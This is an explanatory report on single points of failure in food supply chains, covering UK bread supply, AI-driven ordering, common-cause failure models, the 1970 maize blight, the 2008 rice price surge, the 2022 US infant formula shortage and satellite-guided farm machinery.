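# Single points of failure in automated food supply chains

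## From farm to shop: who handles the food and what software decides

A food supply chain is the series of farms, stores, factories, warehouses, lorries and shops through which a crop or an animal becomes food. In rich countries, fairly few firms run the middle of the chain, using software to control grain drying, time ovens, plan routes and reorder stock. A single point of failure is one plant, firm, signal or piece of software whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The term comes from engineering, where the designer of a power station looks for such points and adds a backup to each, such as a second pump or cable. Nobody designed the food supply as a whole, and people tend to discover its single points of failure when one of them fails.

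Since 2021, attackers have hit grain cooperatives, the meatpacker JBS and grocery wholesalers, often with ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. In 2026, attackers hit supermarket refrigeration in Europe. Over the same period, food firms began to hand forecasting and ordering to AI. Some use AI agents, which can take actions such as placing an order rather than only giving advice.

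The harm a failure does depends on factors such as how many days of stock lie past the point of failure and whether another plant has spare capacity. Bread is a good product to follow because Britain's competition regulator examined the whole industry in 2026 before ruling on a merger of two large bakers.

### A loaf of bread, stage by stage

The chain starts before the farm, with seed, fertiliser, diesel and machinery. Many arable farmers now use precision agriculture, in which satellite positioning, sensors and software steer the machines and control how much seed and chemical they apply. Timing matters more on the farm than at any later stage. If a combine harvester will not start in a dry week in August, the farmer can lose part of the crop, whereas the same fault in January only requires a repair.

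British farmers harvest wheat once a year, in late summer, and much of it then sits in farm sheds and merchants' silos for months. This is the only stage of the chain with a large buffer stock (a reserve of food or inputs, measured in days or weeks of normal use). Computers run many of the dryers and fans that keep the grain from spoiling. Computers that control physical equipment are called operational technology, as distinct from the office systems that handle orders and invoices.

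Stocks shrink quickly after the silo. nabim's *COVID-19*, a notice from the UK flour millers' association issued during the pandemic, lists three to five days of grain at the mills, one to three days of flour at the mills, one or two days of flour at the bakeries, and then daily deliveries of bread to the shops. The millers described this as close to just-in-time supply, in which each firm receives goods shortly before it needs them and holds little stock. The arrangement saves storage, capital and, with fresh food, waste, but it leaves every firm dependent on its next delivery. Bakers turn about 14,000 tonnes of flour a day into some 12 million loaves, 2 million pizzas and 10 million cakes and biscuits.

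Add the figures up and there are five to ten days of supply between the mill gate and the oven. That total flatters the chain, though, because only the stock beyond a break is any use:

- If grain stops reaching the mills, bakers can carry on for the full five to ten days.
- If the mills stop grinding but can still load lorries, bakers have two to five days.
- If the bakeries stop, flour piles up behind them and the shops have whatever bread arrived that morning.

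Most British bread is plant bread, the trade's name for the sliced, wrapped loaves that factories bake on long production lines. Operational technology runs much of this work. Irwin's, a baker in Northern Ireland, has lines that bake, cool and pack pancakes and similar goods continuously and without manual handling, according to the provisional findings in the *Interim Report* (2026) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Bakers cannot stockpile bread because, as the consultancy Logistics Bureau points out, a loaf baked at 3 a.m. has to be on the shelf by morning and comes off within days. The biggest bakers have therefore invested in software that forecasts demand and plans delivery routes.

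Most groceries travel from factory to shop through a retailer's regional distribution centre, where software tracks the stock and decides what goes on each lorry. Bread skips this stage. The merging bakers told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Tesco, Sainsbury's, Asda and Co-op want it delivered directly to each store six or seven times a week. Only three suppliers in Great Britain have a nationwide network that can deliver six days a week, according to the CMA's *Final Report* (2026), and the merger puts two of them under one owner. Smaller bakers could replace them only partly, at best. One customer in Northern Ireland described local bakeries that deliver within 20 to 30 miles and generally cannot deliver six days a week.

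Supermarket chains increasingly use software to work out from past sales how many loaves to order for the next day. Many convenience stores in Northern Ireland have an older arrangement, in which a van driver looks at the shelf each day, guesses how much bread will sell, leaves that much, and takes back what did not sell, on a sale-or-return basis. The driver could presumably go on doing this with the network down, provided that the bakery could still bake. The ability to keep working by hand or on paper when the digital system is down is called manual fallback. It matters because ransomware can stop a bakery without affecting its ovens. If the office system is locked and nobody has a copy of the orders, the drivers do not know where to take the bread.

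Bread needs no refrigeration, but meat, milk and ready meals depend on the cold chain, which is unbroken refrigeration from processing to sale. For these foods, a stopped machine delays the next delivery and can also spoil the stock already in the building.

### Software that advises, software that acts, AI that coordinates

This report distinguishes three degrees of automation, which give software different amounts of power over the food. Advisory software produces a forecast or a suggested order, and a person decides what to do with it. In-firm automation places the order or sets the production schedule itself, within limits that the firm's staff have chosen. In cross-firm coordination, AI systems working for several companies jointly determine who supplies what to whom.

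*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lines from the research literature and says what people do in each case. Where software interprets the situation, people check its interpretation and set the objectives. Where it plans and executes (replenishing stock, say), people define the constraints and supervise. Where it coordinates several decision-makers, people monitor the objectives and step in when necessary. This top category can include several agents inside one company. For food supply, it seems better to draw the line at the boundary of the firm, because a manager has the authority to switch off a misbehaving system in their own company but not across a whole chain of companies.

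Trumpler and colleagues also separate authority, meaning which decisions a system may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Software classed as advisory can therefore be automatic in practice, for example when a planner has to approve several thousand suggested orders before noon and approves them all unread.

Examples of the first two degrees are easy to find among American grocers. Retail Dive's *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (2026) reports that Albertsons has given its warehouse workers a program that advises them on whether a pallet of strawberries meets the company's standard. It also describes systems that come closer to action. Hy-Vee has brought in RELEX software for forecasting, ordering and replenishing fresh food, and Grocery Outlet is adding an Afresh system for ordering across departments. How much these two systems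 decide without a person depends on their settings, which grocers seldom publish. Coordination across firms is harder to find. The nearest case is probably Walmart, which uses Pactum AI's agents to negotiate with its many smaller suppliers, but those agents act only for Walmart. SmartBrief's *FMI Midwinter 2026* reports that speakers at an industry conference described suppliers, distributors and retailers using shared data and AI tools to work more closely together, a step towards coordination by machine, though people still manage it.

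AI in food supply chains commonly advises people, who then make the decisions. Its use has spread quickly: 68% of the food retailers that the trade association FMI surveyed in February 2026 used AI, up from 47% in 2025, as Grocery Dive (2026) reported from a sample of 70 retailers and wholesalers. Among suppliers, the figure was already 93% in the 2025 survey. But in a survey of more than 500 supply chain leaders in retail, wholesale and manufacturing, RELEX Solutions' *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) found that 54% preferred AI that recommends while people decide, and only 10% trusted it with critical decisions without human review. The low figure is more believable because RELEX sells this kind of automation and would benefit from a higher one. IT Supply Chain's *Fewer Supply Chain Leaders Say Their Organisations Are Ready for the Future* reports a similar pattern from a survey by RELEX's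 competitor Blue Yonder, in which 45% of respondents use machine learning and predictive AI and 8% use agentic AI. *AI's New Mandate in Supply Chains*, by the consultancy BCG, puts most companies at the stage of forecasting and limited automation. These surveys probably undercount automation within companies, because they ask about "critical" decisions or "agentic" products and so miss programs such as one that has reordered tinned tomatoes by a fixed rule for fifteen years.

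### Concentration and shared components

People are more likely to notice when a large baker stops production than when a small one does. Concentration is the share of a market, or of capacity, that the few largest firms or plants hold. Economists usually measure it in two ways. The four-firm share adds the percentage shares of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl index adds the squares of every firm's percentage share, so a big firm counts for more than several small ones with the same combined share.

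If ten firms each have 10% of a market, the four-firm share is 40% and the Herfindahl index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If two of them merge, the four-firm share rises to 50% and the index to 20² + 8 × 10² = 1,200. A single firm with the entire market would have an index of 10,000.

For comparison, Associated British Foods (owner of Allied Bakeries and the Kingsmill brand) and Hovis will together have an estimated 35% of the UK bread market after they merge, according to Food Manufacture's *CMA makes final decision on ABF-Hovis merger* (2026). That share alone adds 35² = 1,225 to the index, more than all ten firms in the example combined. Meatpacking and the grain trade are better-known cases of high concentration.

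The bread merger also shows why greater concentration can either weaken or protect resilience. One customer told the CMA that when it has trouble with Allied Bakeries or Hovis it can turn to the other, an option that the merger removes. A second customer preferred a merger to the risk of either baker collapsing without a buyer, which it said would leave the rest of the industry without the capacity to meet national demand. The CMA cleared the deal in June 2026 because it expected Allied Bakeries, after 14 years of heavy losses, to close otherwise.

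Both customers were worried about spare capacity, meaning plant, transport or labour that is normally idle and can take over when another part stops. Allied Bakeries had been cutting capacity to save money, and the supermarket chain Morrisons closed its Rathbones bakery in 2026. It is hard to see who would pay to keep ovens idle instead. Retailers have thin margins too, averaging 2.1% in 2025 among the mostly American firms that FMI (2026) surveyed. Some spare capacity is also less useful than it looks. Bread lorries often travel part-empty because delivery windows and driving time, rather than space for loaves, limit each round. A rival's lorry could bring extra bread to the shops it already visits, but it could not add many new shops to its round.

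A firm's market share is only a loose guide to how much disruption a failure would cause. A fire at one of a large baker's sites leaves the others working, but a fault in an ordering system they all use disrupts every site. Separate firms can be exposed in the same way through a shared component, which is a product, service or model that many of them use, so that one fault reaches them all. RELEX may be an example. The Shelby Report (2026) lists M&S Food, the discounter Dollar Tree and the convenience-store chain Circle K among RELEX's customers, and has also reported that the wholesaler AWG chose it for forecasting across about 3,500 stores. The Herfindahl index of the grocery trade does not measure this dependence. If ten grocers each hold a tenth of the market, the index is 1,000 even if all ten order through one program, while the index for the market for that program is 10,000.

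A failure can affect all of a vendor's customers at once only if it comes from something they share, such as a faulty update, a data centre, or a security flaw present in every installation. Each customer has its own data and settings, and a mistake in those affects only that customer.

### When ten plants fail like one

Correlated failure means many units failing together because they share a cause. Engineers in safety-critical industries call it common-cause failure, and it worries them because it can defeat redundancy, as *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, from Rausand and Lundteigen's reliability course, explains. A second pump is no help if whatever stopped the first one stops both. The nuclear industry did most of the early work. American regulators published a first guideline in 1975, and *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming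 and colleagues, 1989) later described the methods in detail.

A small example shows how much a shared cause matters. Ten processors hold 10% of capacity each, and each has a 2% chance of stopping in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more stop in the same week is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{10-k}\approx 7.4\times 10^{-7}$$

or about once in 1.3 million weeks, which is some 26,000 years. Nobody would plan for that.

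Now suppose a tenth of each processor's risk comes from a cause that stops all ten, such as a fault in software they all use. Each processor still has a 2% chance of stopping in a given week, but 0.2% now comes from the shared cause and 1.8% from its own problems. All ten therefore stop together about once in 500 weeks, or slightly more often than once a decade. Losses of half the capacity or more become roughly 2,700 times as frequent. The average loss is still 2% of capacity, apart from a negligible difference from weeks when both kinds of problem coincide.

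This is the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta (β) as the fraction of a unit's failure rate that comes from the shared cause, and treats the rest as independent. With a weekly risk *p*, the group fails together with probability β*p* and each unit fails alone with probability (1 − β)*p*. The example uses a β of 0.1, but the result does not depend on that choice. Even a β of 0.01 gives a total stop once in 5,000 weeks, about 270 times as often as independent failure would take out half the capacity.

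A manager would find it hard to tell the two industries apart from ordinary experience. At least one processor is down in 18% of weeks in the industry where processors fail independently, and in 17% of weeks in the one with the shared cause. The industry with the shared cause also has a 37% chance of going 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, without a joint stop.

The two also need different protection. When one processor of ten stops, the other nine can make up the loss by each producing a ninth more. When two stop, the remaining eight must each produce a quarter more. Modest spare capacity is enough for most bad weeks like these, but it does nothing when all ten stop, because it is in the same ten plants. Buffer stock, a manual fallback, or a supplier that does not use the shared component helps in that case.

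Users of the beta factor model know it is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states that all units in the group fail whenever the common cause occurs, so the model cannot represent a fault that stops six plants but spares four because they had put off an update. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* describes an alternative, the alpha model, which assigns separate probabilities to two units failing together, three failing together, and so on. The alpha model is more realistic but needs more data.

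Data are the bigger difficulty. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on digital control systems, identifies the lack of failure records as a main obstacle to estimating such figures for software. The tenth in the example is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate for food. The paper also notes that one component can belong to several groups with different shared causes. A bakery, for example, may share its ordering software with a rival 300 miles away, its electricity supply with the factory next door, and its wheat supply with nearly everybody.

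The model has two further limits that matter for food in particular. It assumes that the shared cause occurs at random, at a steady rate, which fits corrosion better than extortion, because an extortionist can choose to attack in the week before Christmas. It also ignores how long a fault lasts, so a fault that staff repair in an afternoon counts the same as one that lasts three weeks. A mill with a day or more of flour in store could keep supplying its customers through a short stop, but no mill in nabim's figures could do so for three weeks.

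## Three food shocks without a computer failure: maize in 1970, rice in 2008, infant formula in 2022

Shared causes disrupted food supplies long before software helped run them. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the US maize crop because most of the plants had inherited the same weakness. Between late 2007 and spring 2008 the world price of rice tripled despite good harvests, as governments hurried to protect their own consumers. In 2022 parents spent months searching for infant formula after one American factory closed. Because no computer failed in these cases, it is easier to see how each shortage developed.

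### Maize: one weakness in most of the crop

American farmers mostly plant hybrid maize, which seed firms produce by crossing two inbred lines. A maize plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers in its ears, so it can pollinate itself, and the resulting seed is not a hybrid. Firms used to prevent this by sending crews each summer to pull the tassels off every plant in the seed-bearing rows. They later found it cheaper to breed seed-bearing lines whose tassels made no working pollen. The trait they used, Texas male sterility, is carried in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. A plant inherits its cytoplasm only from its mother, so every seed from such a line carried the Texas cytoplasm.

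By 1970 most of the country's hybrid seed had Texas cytoplasm. Farmers could still choose among many different hybrids from competing firms. In a statement that spring, which AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* calls prophetic, Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, noted that using many inbred lines gave the hybrids genetic variability. But that variability was in the nucleus, and the fungus attacked through the cytoplasm.

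According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969, when a new strain of the fungus, race T, appeared. It makes a toxin that severely damages plants with Texas cytoplasm but does little harm to others. Geneticists later traced both the sterility and the sensitivity to the toxin to a single gene in the plant's mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, so breeders who wanted the sterility also got the sensitivity. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the genes for the toxin in ancestral species of the fungus, which suggests that the toxin is very old, whereas the planting of sensitive maize across half a continent was new. A second fungus that targeted the same maize appeared at about the same time, which makes it harder to attribute the epidemic to one chance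 mutation.

There had been warnings. Researchers had found the strain in the Philippines in 1961, according to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017). In Wisconsin, where a related disease was damaging seed fields, Deane Arny and a colleague planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only those with the Texas type were susceptible (*Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn*, University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025).

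Webgrower's *corn panic*, a reposted history of the epidemic, traces the blight from southern Florida in February 1970 to heavy infections in Alabama and Mississippi in May. By 18 June it had spread throughout Florida and reached coastal Texas. The wind carried spores north in an unusually warm, wet season. Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts it at about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's figure of 25% seems high beside these two estimates from specialists in the disease.

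Some people doubt that uniformity was to blame. A commenter on *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post about the epidemic, pointed out that Florida's yields fell about as far in 1977 and 1998, and asked why 1971 went so well if the crop was that fragile. Weather affected how far and how fast the fungus spread, but it cannot explain the Wisconsin result, because both sets of plants grew in the same weather.

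The loss was much smaller than the share of susceptible plants, partly because the fungus reached many northern fields only after much of the grain had formed. Most of the maize also went to livestock, which can eat other grains. The epidemic lasted only one year, which Balint-Kurti and Pataky find remarkable. Seed firms still had lines with normal cytoplasm, and over the winter they grew extra seed from them in Hawaii and other warm places. They also went back to pulling tassels by hand. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* describes the replacement hybrids as lower-performing but resistant. There was not enough of this seed for every farm in 1971, but the weather that year was less favourable to the fungus. The industry recovered quickly because it could return to a manual method it had abandoned only recently. Recovery would have been harder if the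 resistant lines had been lost, or if nobody had remembered how to organise the crews.

The US National Academy of Sciences examined the epidemic in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). It blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made American maize plants as alike as identical twins, and concluded that most other major crops were also uniform enough to be vulnerable. Fear of similar outbreaks prompted the report, according to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). In cotton, for example, six varieties covered 68% of the area planted in 1970, a figure that *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* takes from the Academy's committee. But counting varieties would not have revealed the danger in maize, because hybrids sold under different names by different firms shared Texas cytoplasm. A buyer who chose five hybrids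 to spread the risk could easily have ended up with Texas cytoplasm in all five.

### Rice: governments that all did the same thing

Between October 2007 and April 2008, the price of a standard grade of Thai rice rose from $335 a tonne to more than $1,000, according to Dawe, an economist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Slayton, the founder of a rice trade journal. No epidemic struck the rice crop in 2007 or 2008, and no war or blockade closed the main shipping routes. Even during the food crisis of 1973–74, the price had not doubled within six months. After adjusting for inflation, however, the 2008 peak was well below the earlier one.

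Less than a tenth of the world's rice crop crosses a border. Dawe's comparison of the cereal markets shows that a few countries supply most of those exports, while imports are spread over many buyers. One exporting government can therefore remove a large part of the exported supply by decree.

India was the first to restrict rice exports. In October 2007, with imported wheat expensive, it banned exports of ordinary rice to keep food cheap at home. It then replaced the ban with a minimum export price, which it raised several times before banning exports again. In early 2008 Vietnam stopped its exporters from signing new contracts. Buyers who had relied on either country turned to Thailand, and Thai prices climbed. The Philippines, one of the largest importers, feared it would not find enough rice and sought very large quantities in public tenders, so every seller could see how anxious it was.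 In April it received offers above $1,000 a tonne. Each price rise gave other exporters a reason to keep their rice and other importers a reason to buy early. Farmers, traders and households who expected higher prices held on to what they had.

Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, calls the 2008 rice crisis a "man-made" fire and holds the governments of India, Vietnam and the Philippines responsible, while accepting that none of them intended it. Their fear about supplies had some basis. Dawe notes that in the 1970s some suppliers diverted shipments already at sea when another buyer offered more. Other governments also intervened in trade. In an FAO survey of 81 developing countries, 43 had cut import taxes and 25 had banned or restricted exports.

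Economists call this price insulation, because a government is trying to keep a change in the world price from reaching its own shops. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, studied what happens when many governments try it at once. Suppose that a shortfall would raise the world price by 10% if every government left trade alone. People would eat a little less, farmers would grow a little more, and the market would balance. But people respond to the price in their own country. If governments let through only half of any change, the world price has to rise by 20% to produce the 10% rise at home that balances the market. In general,

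$$\Delta P_{\text{world}} = \frac{\Delta P_0}{\alpha}$$

where $\Delta P_0$ is the rise without intervention and α is the share of the change that governments let through, assuming for simplicity that all let through the same share. With α at 0.5, the world price swings twice as far and its variance is four times as large, a ratio that also appears in the published article. The domestic price rises by $\alpha \times \Delta P_{\text{world}}$, which is $\Delta P_0$ again, exactly as if nobody had done anything. Martin and Anderson compare it to a stadium crowd that stands up for a better view. A government that insulates alone does protect its consumers, at the expense of everyone else's, and this is why the others follow.

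Martin and Anderson attribute 45% of the rise in rice prices from 2006 to 2008, and 30% of the rise in wheat prices, to insulation. In the simple model, 45% would mean that governments let a little over half of the change in the world price reach their domestic markets. Martin and Anderson also found that industrial countries insulated much less than in 1972–74, but this made little difference to rice prices, because countries that do not class themselves as developing eat only 3% of the world's rice.

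Headey (2011), in *Rethinking the global food crisis*, gives trade an even larger role, concluding from monthly US and Thai export data that export restrictions and sudden increases in demand explain nearly all of the surge in rice prices. This is compatible with Martin and Anderson's estimate, which covers only how governments changed the gap between domestic and world prices over two years. Headey also counts panic buying and concentrates on the months of the surge.

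The rival explanations that Headey reviews are financial speculation, a weak dollar, low interest rates and shrinking grain stocks. All of these could raise grain prices in general, and Headey accepts that underlying conditions had already raised food prices before the peak. But they fit wheat and maize better than rice, because they don't by themselves explain why rice prices rose so much faster. Wheat and maize prices roughly doubled over five years, while Headey describes a tripling for rice "in a matter of months rather than years".

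The way the surge ended also suggests that fear was driving it. Japan was holding about 1.5 million tons of good rice that world trade rules had required it to import from the United States, and it could not re-export it without American consent. Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer lobbied for a deal to let Japan sell the rice to the Philippines. Both governments agreed in mid-May 2008, and the radio station KBIA (2011) reported that the announcement alone was enough to start prices falling. Prices dropped 14% in one week and kept falling for the rest of the year, even though Japan never shipped the rice.

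Good harvests and a buffer stock of roughly a twentieth of a year's world trade limited the damage. The stock calmed buyers without leaving its warehouses, which would not have worked after a real crop failure, when people would have needed the rice itself. In the common-cause failures that the beta-factor model describes, one outside event stops every unit at once. In 2008, by contrast, each government's reaction made the next government more likely to react. Similar AI models ordering for rival grocers could conceivably repeat this pattern.

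### Infant formula: one factory and few substitutes

Shoppers who cannot find rice can buy pasta, but babies who rely on formula have no such substitute. The National Academies' *Infant Formula Demand and Supply Before the 2022 Shortage* (2024) estimates that more than a million American infants under six months were fed only formula. Abbott (42%), Reckitt (38%) and Gerber (15%) together held about 95% of the US market before the shortage, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Formula Safety and Supply* (2022). Those shares alone give a Herfindahl index of 3,433, more than three times the figure for ten equal firms.

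Abbott's factory in Sturgis, Michigan, made about 40% of its main brand, Similac, and supplied roughly one in six formula-fed babies. Calamari (2022), the head of Abbott's US nutrition business, gave Congress these figures in *Testimony of Christopher J. Calamari*. They are consistent with Abbott's 42% market share, since 40% of 42% is about 17%. While Sturgis was closed, Abbott made less than half its potential output of powdered formula for the United States. The plant was also Abbott's only source of metabolic formulas, which babies with certain inherited disorders need because ordinary formula or breast milk can harm them.

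Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went to Sturgis on 31 January 2022, after reports of sick infants and allegations by a former employee. They found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young babies, on surfaces in the factory. The strains they found did not match the samples from two of the infants, and Abbott still disputes that its formula made anyone ill. On 17 February the company recalled several powders and stopped production. It restarted the plant in early June, but a flood closed it again within two weeks.

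#### How empty were the shelves?

Formula was already scarce before the recall. The pandemic had disrupted production, as families first stockpiled formula and then bought less while they used it up. The data firm Datasembly put the out-of-stock rate at 2–8% in early 2021, 23% in January 2022 and 43% by 8 May, the figure that many newspapers printed. But the House committee's memo also gives an estimate of 21% for the end of that week, from the research firm IRI. NielsenIQ's *The numbers behind the baby formula shortage* (2022) shows a milder shortage still, with average shelf availability of 85.4% in the year to the end of April, against 89.9% in 2021.

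Much of the gap comes from what each firm counts. Datasembly counts products, so a sold-out size that few people buy matters as much as a sold-out best-seller. IRI bases its rate on purchases. If four of a shop's ten products are missing and those four normally make up a fifth of sales, Datasembly's method gives 40% and IRI's about 20%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much formula was missing nationally, and the higher one to how often parents couldn't find the product they came for. Neither is a good guide to rural areas, because the data firms usually leave out small shops. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) reports out-of-stock rates above 90% in several states.

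Yet the FDA believed production had already recovered. Reckitt and Gerber had raised their output so much that, by the agency's account, total production in the four weeks to mid-May exceeded that of the four weeks before the recall. Some of the formula was in people's homes. Purchases rose above their usual level in May, and in a survey of 178 families that used formula, 20% had at least four weeks' supply at home. Hoarding explained only part of this, because manufacturers had also switched to larger tubs, and parents who changed brands were left with half-used ones. Officials knew how much formula the factories made but could not trace it between factory and shop, so they could not direct it to the places that had run out.

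#### Contracts with a sole supplier

More than half of US formula is bought through WIC, the federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children. Each state's WIC agency gives one company an exclusive contract in return for a large rebate, and families can normally use their benefits only for that company's brand. Shops then give that brand most of the shelf space, so other customers tend to buy it too. The shortage began in the 36 states and the District of Columbia where Abbott held the contracts.

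Federal officials let states pay for other brands, and Abbott agreed to cover the rebates. Reckitt and Gerber could then earn the full wholesale price in Abbott's states, while they still owed a rebate on every can in their own. So they sent formula to Abbott's states, which relieved the shortage there but spread it to the others. The officials could waive the rules only because the pandemic disaster declarations were still in force. In nine states, parents also had to visit a clinic to switch their benefit cards to another brand.

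Sources disagree about whether the contracts caused the shortage. The Federal Trade Commission concluded, in a passage quoted in FERN's *FTC*, that they make a single contamination more likely to have "outsized effects". The Cicero Institute's *Restoring Competition to the Infant Formula Market* (2026) calls them a legal monopoly that raises prices and weakens supply. The National Academies' *Vulnerabilities and Recommendations* (2024) disagrees about the national market, which was at least as concentrated before competitive bidding became standard in 1989. When states tried sharing contracts among several firms in the 1980s, WIC paid considerably more.

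The Academies' committee holds that the concentration of production matters most. This seems right as an account of how the shortage began, because ending the contracts would not by itself have created a second plant like Sturgis. The contracts help to explain why the shortage was so uneven, and why a mother in a state with an Abbott contract could not simply buy another brand. Capacity and concentration are hard to separate when one site makes 40% of a leading brand, though Calamari told Congress that the problem was "capacity rather than concentration".

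#### Import rules and the slow recovery

Other countries had formula to sell, but the United States normally imported less than 1% of what it used. Tariffs of 17.5% were one obstacle, but probably not the main one, since imports from Ireland, which were subject to the full tariff, grew faster during the crisis than imports from Chile, which were exempt. The Irish formula came from an Abbott factory that the FDA had already registered. By late May that factory had made nearly 11 million pounds of Similac for the American market, and Abbott was flying it in on almost 50 flights a week.

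Foreign firms without that status had to meet American rules on nutrients, testing and labels. The FDA relaxed these rules on 16 May, three months after the recall, and eventually admitted 22 ordinary formulas from eight companies. Congress did not suspend the tariff until July. Monthly imports rose from around 900 tonnes at the end of 2021 to about 3,000 at their peak.

The plant first restarted less than four months after it closed, but the shortage lasted longer, and there is no agreed date for the recovery. In the week to 24 July, 20% of all formula and 30% of powder was still out of stock, compared with a usual 10%, according to IRI figures in Axios' *Why baby formula shortage is here to stay* (2022). Reckitt was still running its factories around the clock in December, and some of the WIC exceptions lasted until June 2023.

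Spare capacity at rival factories, the Irish imports and a willingness to switch products limited the damage for most families. In the survey of 178 families, 81% changed brand or type, and of those, 60% reported at least one ill effect in the baby, such as stomach trouble. More mothers also breastfed. These substitutes were often useless for babies on specialised formulas, some of whom needed intravenous feeding in hospital. Their reserve was the metabolic formula held at the closed Sturgis factory, which the FDA let Abbott release case by case. During the shortage, one hospital chain built up about six months' supply of some products, but later decided that this was far more than it needed and too expensive to keep.

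## Farm machines that depend on satellites and on their maker

Seed firms recovered from the 1970 maize blight within a year, partly because they could go back to pulling tassels by hand. A farmer whose tractor loses its satellite signal during planting may not have as good a manual alternative. On many large American farms, the tractor steers itself along the row and the driver turns it round at the end of the field. The tractor needs signals from satellites, most of which governments run, and software that the manufacturer controls. A solar storm in May 2024 tested the dependence on satellites, but there has been no comparable test of the dependence on the manufacturer's software.

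### How a tractor holds a straight line

American GPS satellites and their European, Russian and Chinese counterparts continuously broadcast the time. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four of them and calculates its position, usually to within a few metres. That is accurate enough for car navigation but not for a planter with rows 30 inches (76 cm) apart.

Much of the error comes from the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere that delays the signals by an amount that changes from hour to hour. A second receiver, fixed at a surveyed point, can measure the error and transmit a correction to any tractor nearby. The signals reach both receivers through almost the same part of the atmosphere, so the errors almost cancel. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) uses this correction and also tracks the radio wave itself, which has a wavelength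 of about 19 cm for GPS's main signal. This reduces the error to centimetres.

Some farmers put up their own base station, which sends corrections to their tractors by radio. Others subscribe to a network of stations that sends corrections through mobile phone masts, or to a signal relayed by satellite, such as John Deere's StarFire. The US aviation authority also broadcasts a free correction, WAAS, which is accurate enough for spreading fertiliser.

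The tractor stores the line it followed at planting, and other machines use the same line for months, so a sprayer can keep its wheels between the rows. The stored line matters most for peanuts, because they grow underground and the digger's driver cannot see them. Terry Griffin, an economist at Kansas State University, told Space.com in *How the sun threatens your nuts* that farmers without RTK satellite guidance leave at least 11% of the crop in the ground.

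Automatic steering has also changed the machines. Planters used to carry an arm that marked the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Without the arm, manufacturers could build much wider planters, and some now sow 48 rows across 120 feet (37 m). Many planters also shut off individual rows where the ground already has seed, which no driver could do by hand. In *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025) argue that switching the technology off therefore no longer returns a farm to the way it worked before.

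Farmers adopted automatic guidance quickly. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service found it in use on 5.3% of maize acres in 2001 and 58% in 2016. Later surveys found it on 54.5% of soybean acres in 2018 and 64.5% of cotton acres in 2019. By 2023, 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms had it, according to the service's *Precision ag use increases with farm size* (2025). Most small farms do not use it. In 2016, the rate was 73% for the largest fifth of maize farms and 10% for the smallest, according to PNW Ag Network's *USDA Report Says Farmers Adopting Precision Ag at Different Rates*.

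A count of farms therefore understates how much of the crop depends on satellites. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about a third of Illinois farms use satellite guidance. A Deere service manager quoted in Space Weather Archive's *Solar Storms Are Driving Farmers Crazy* (2025) guessed that at least 80% of Midwestern farmers use GPS for something. His figure includes simpler uses such as yield maps, and he was probably thinking of his own customers.

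### The storm of May 2024

The strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years reached Earth on Friday 10 May 2024. Scientists call it the Gannon storm, after the space-weather researcher Jennifer Gannon. Particles from the Sun disturbed the Earth's magnetic field and brought the northern lights as far south as the American maize belt. Many states were in the middle of planting, and some, including Illinois, were already behind because of wet weather.

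The lights and the lost signals had the same cause. Energetic particles knocked electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere, and free electrons delay a satellite signal, so that the satellite appears to be further away than it is. The extra distance in metres is approximately

$$\Delta d = \frac{40.3 \times \text{TEC}}{f^2}$$

where *f* is the signal's frequency in hertz and TEC, the total electron content, is the number of free electrons in a column one metre square between satellite and receiver. At GPS's main frequency, each unit of 10¹⁶ electrons adds about 16 cm. Griffin and colleagues report that the count inside the columns of light rose from under 10 units to more than 60, which would take the delay from at most 1.6 m to almost 10 m.

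Good receivers can remove most of a steady delay of that size by comparing two frequencies. But the delay varied sharply from place to place, so a correction measured at a base station no longer fitted a tractor some miles away. The signals also flickered until some receivers lost them. Younas, Nishimura and colleagues found position errors of up to 70 m in the central United States, using a method that does not rely on a local base station, in *Spatio-Temporal Evolution of Mid-Latitude GPS Scintillation and Position Errors*. Farmers told researchers of tractors that veered 10 to 20 m off course or lost their position completely, according to NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions*.

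The first reports of trouble came from North Dakota at about 3 p.m. Chicago time, and later ones came from progressively further south, as far as Georgia. Farms reported about four hours of trouble that afternoon and evening, with lingering effects over the next two days. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports a peak of about six hours.

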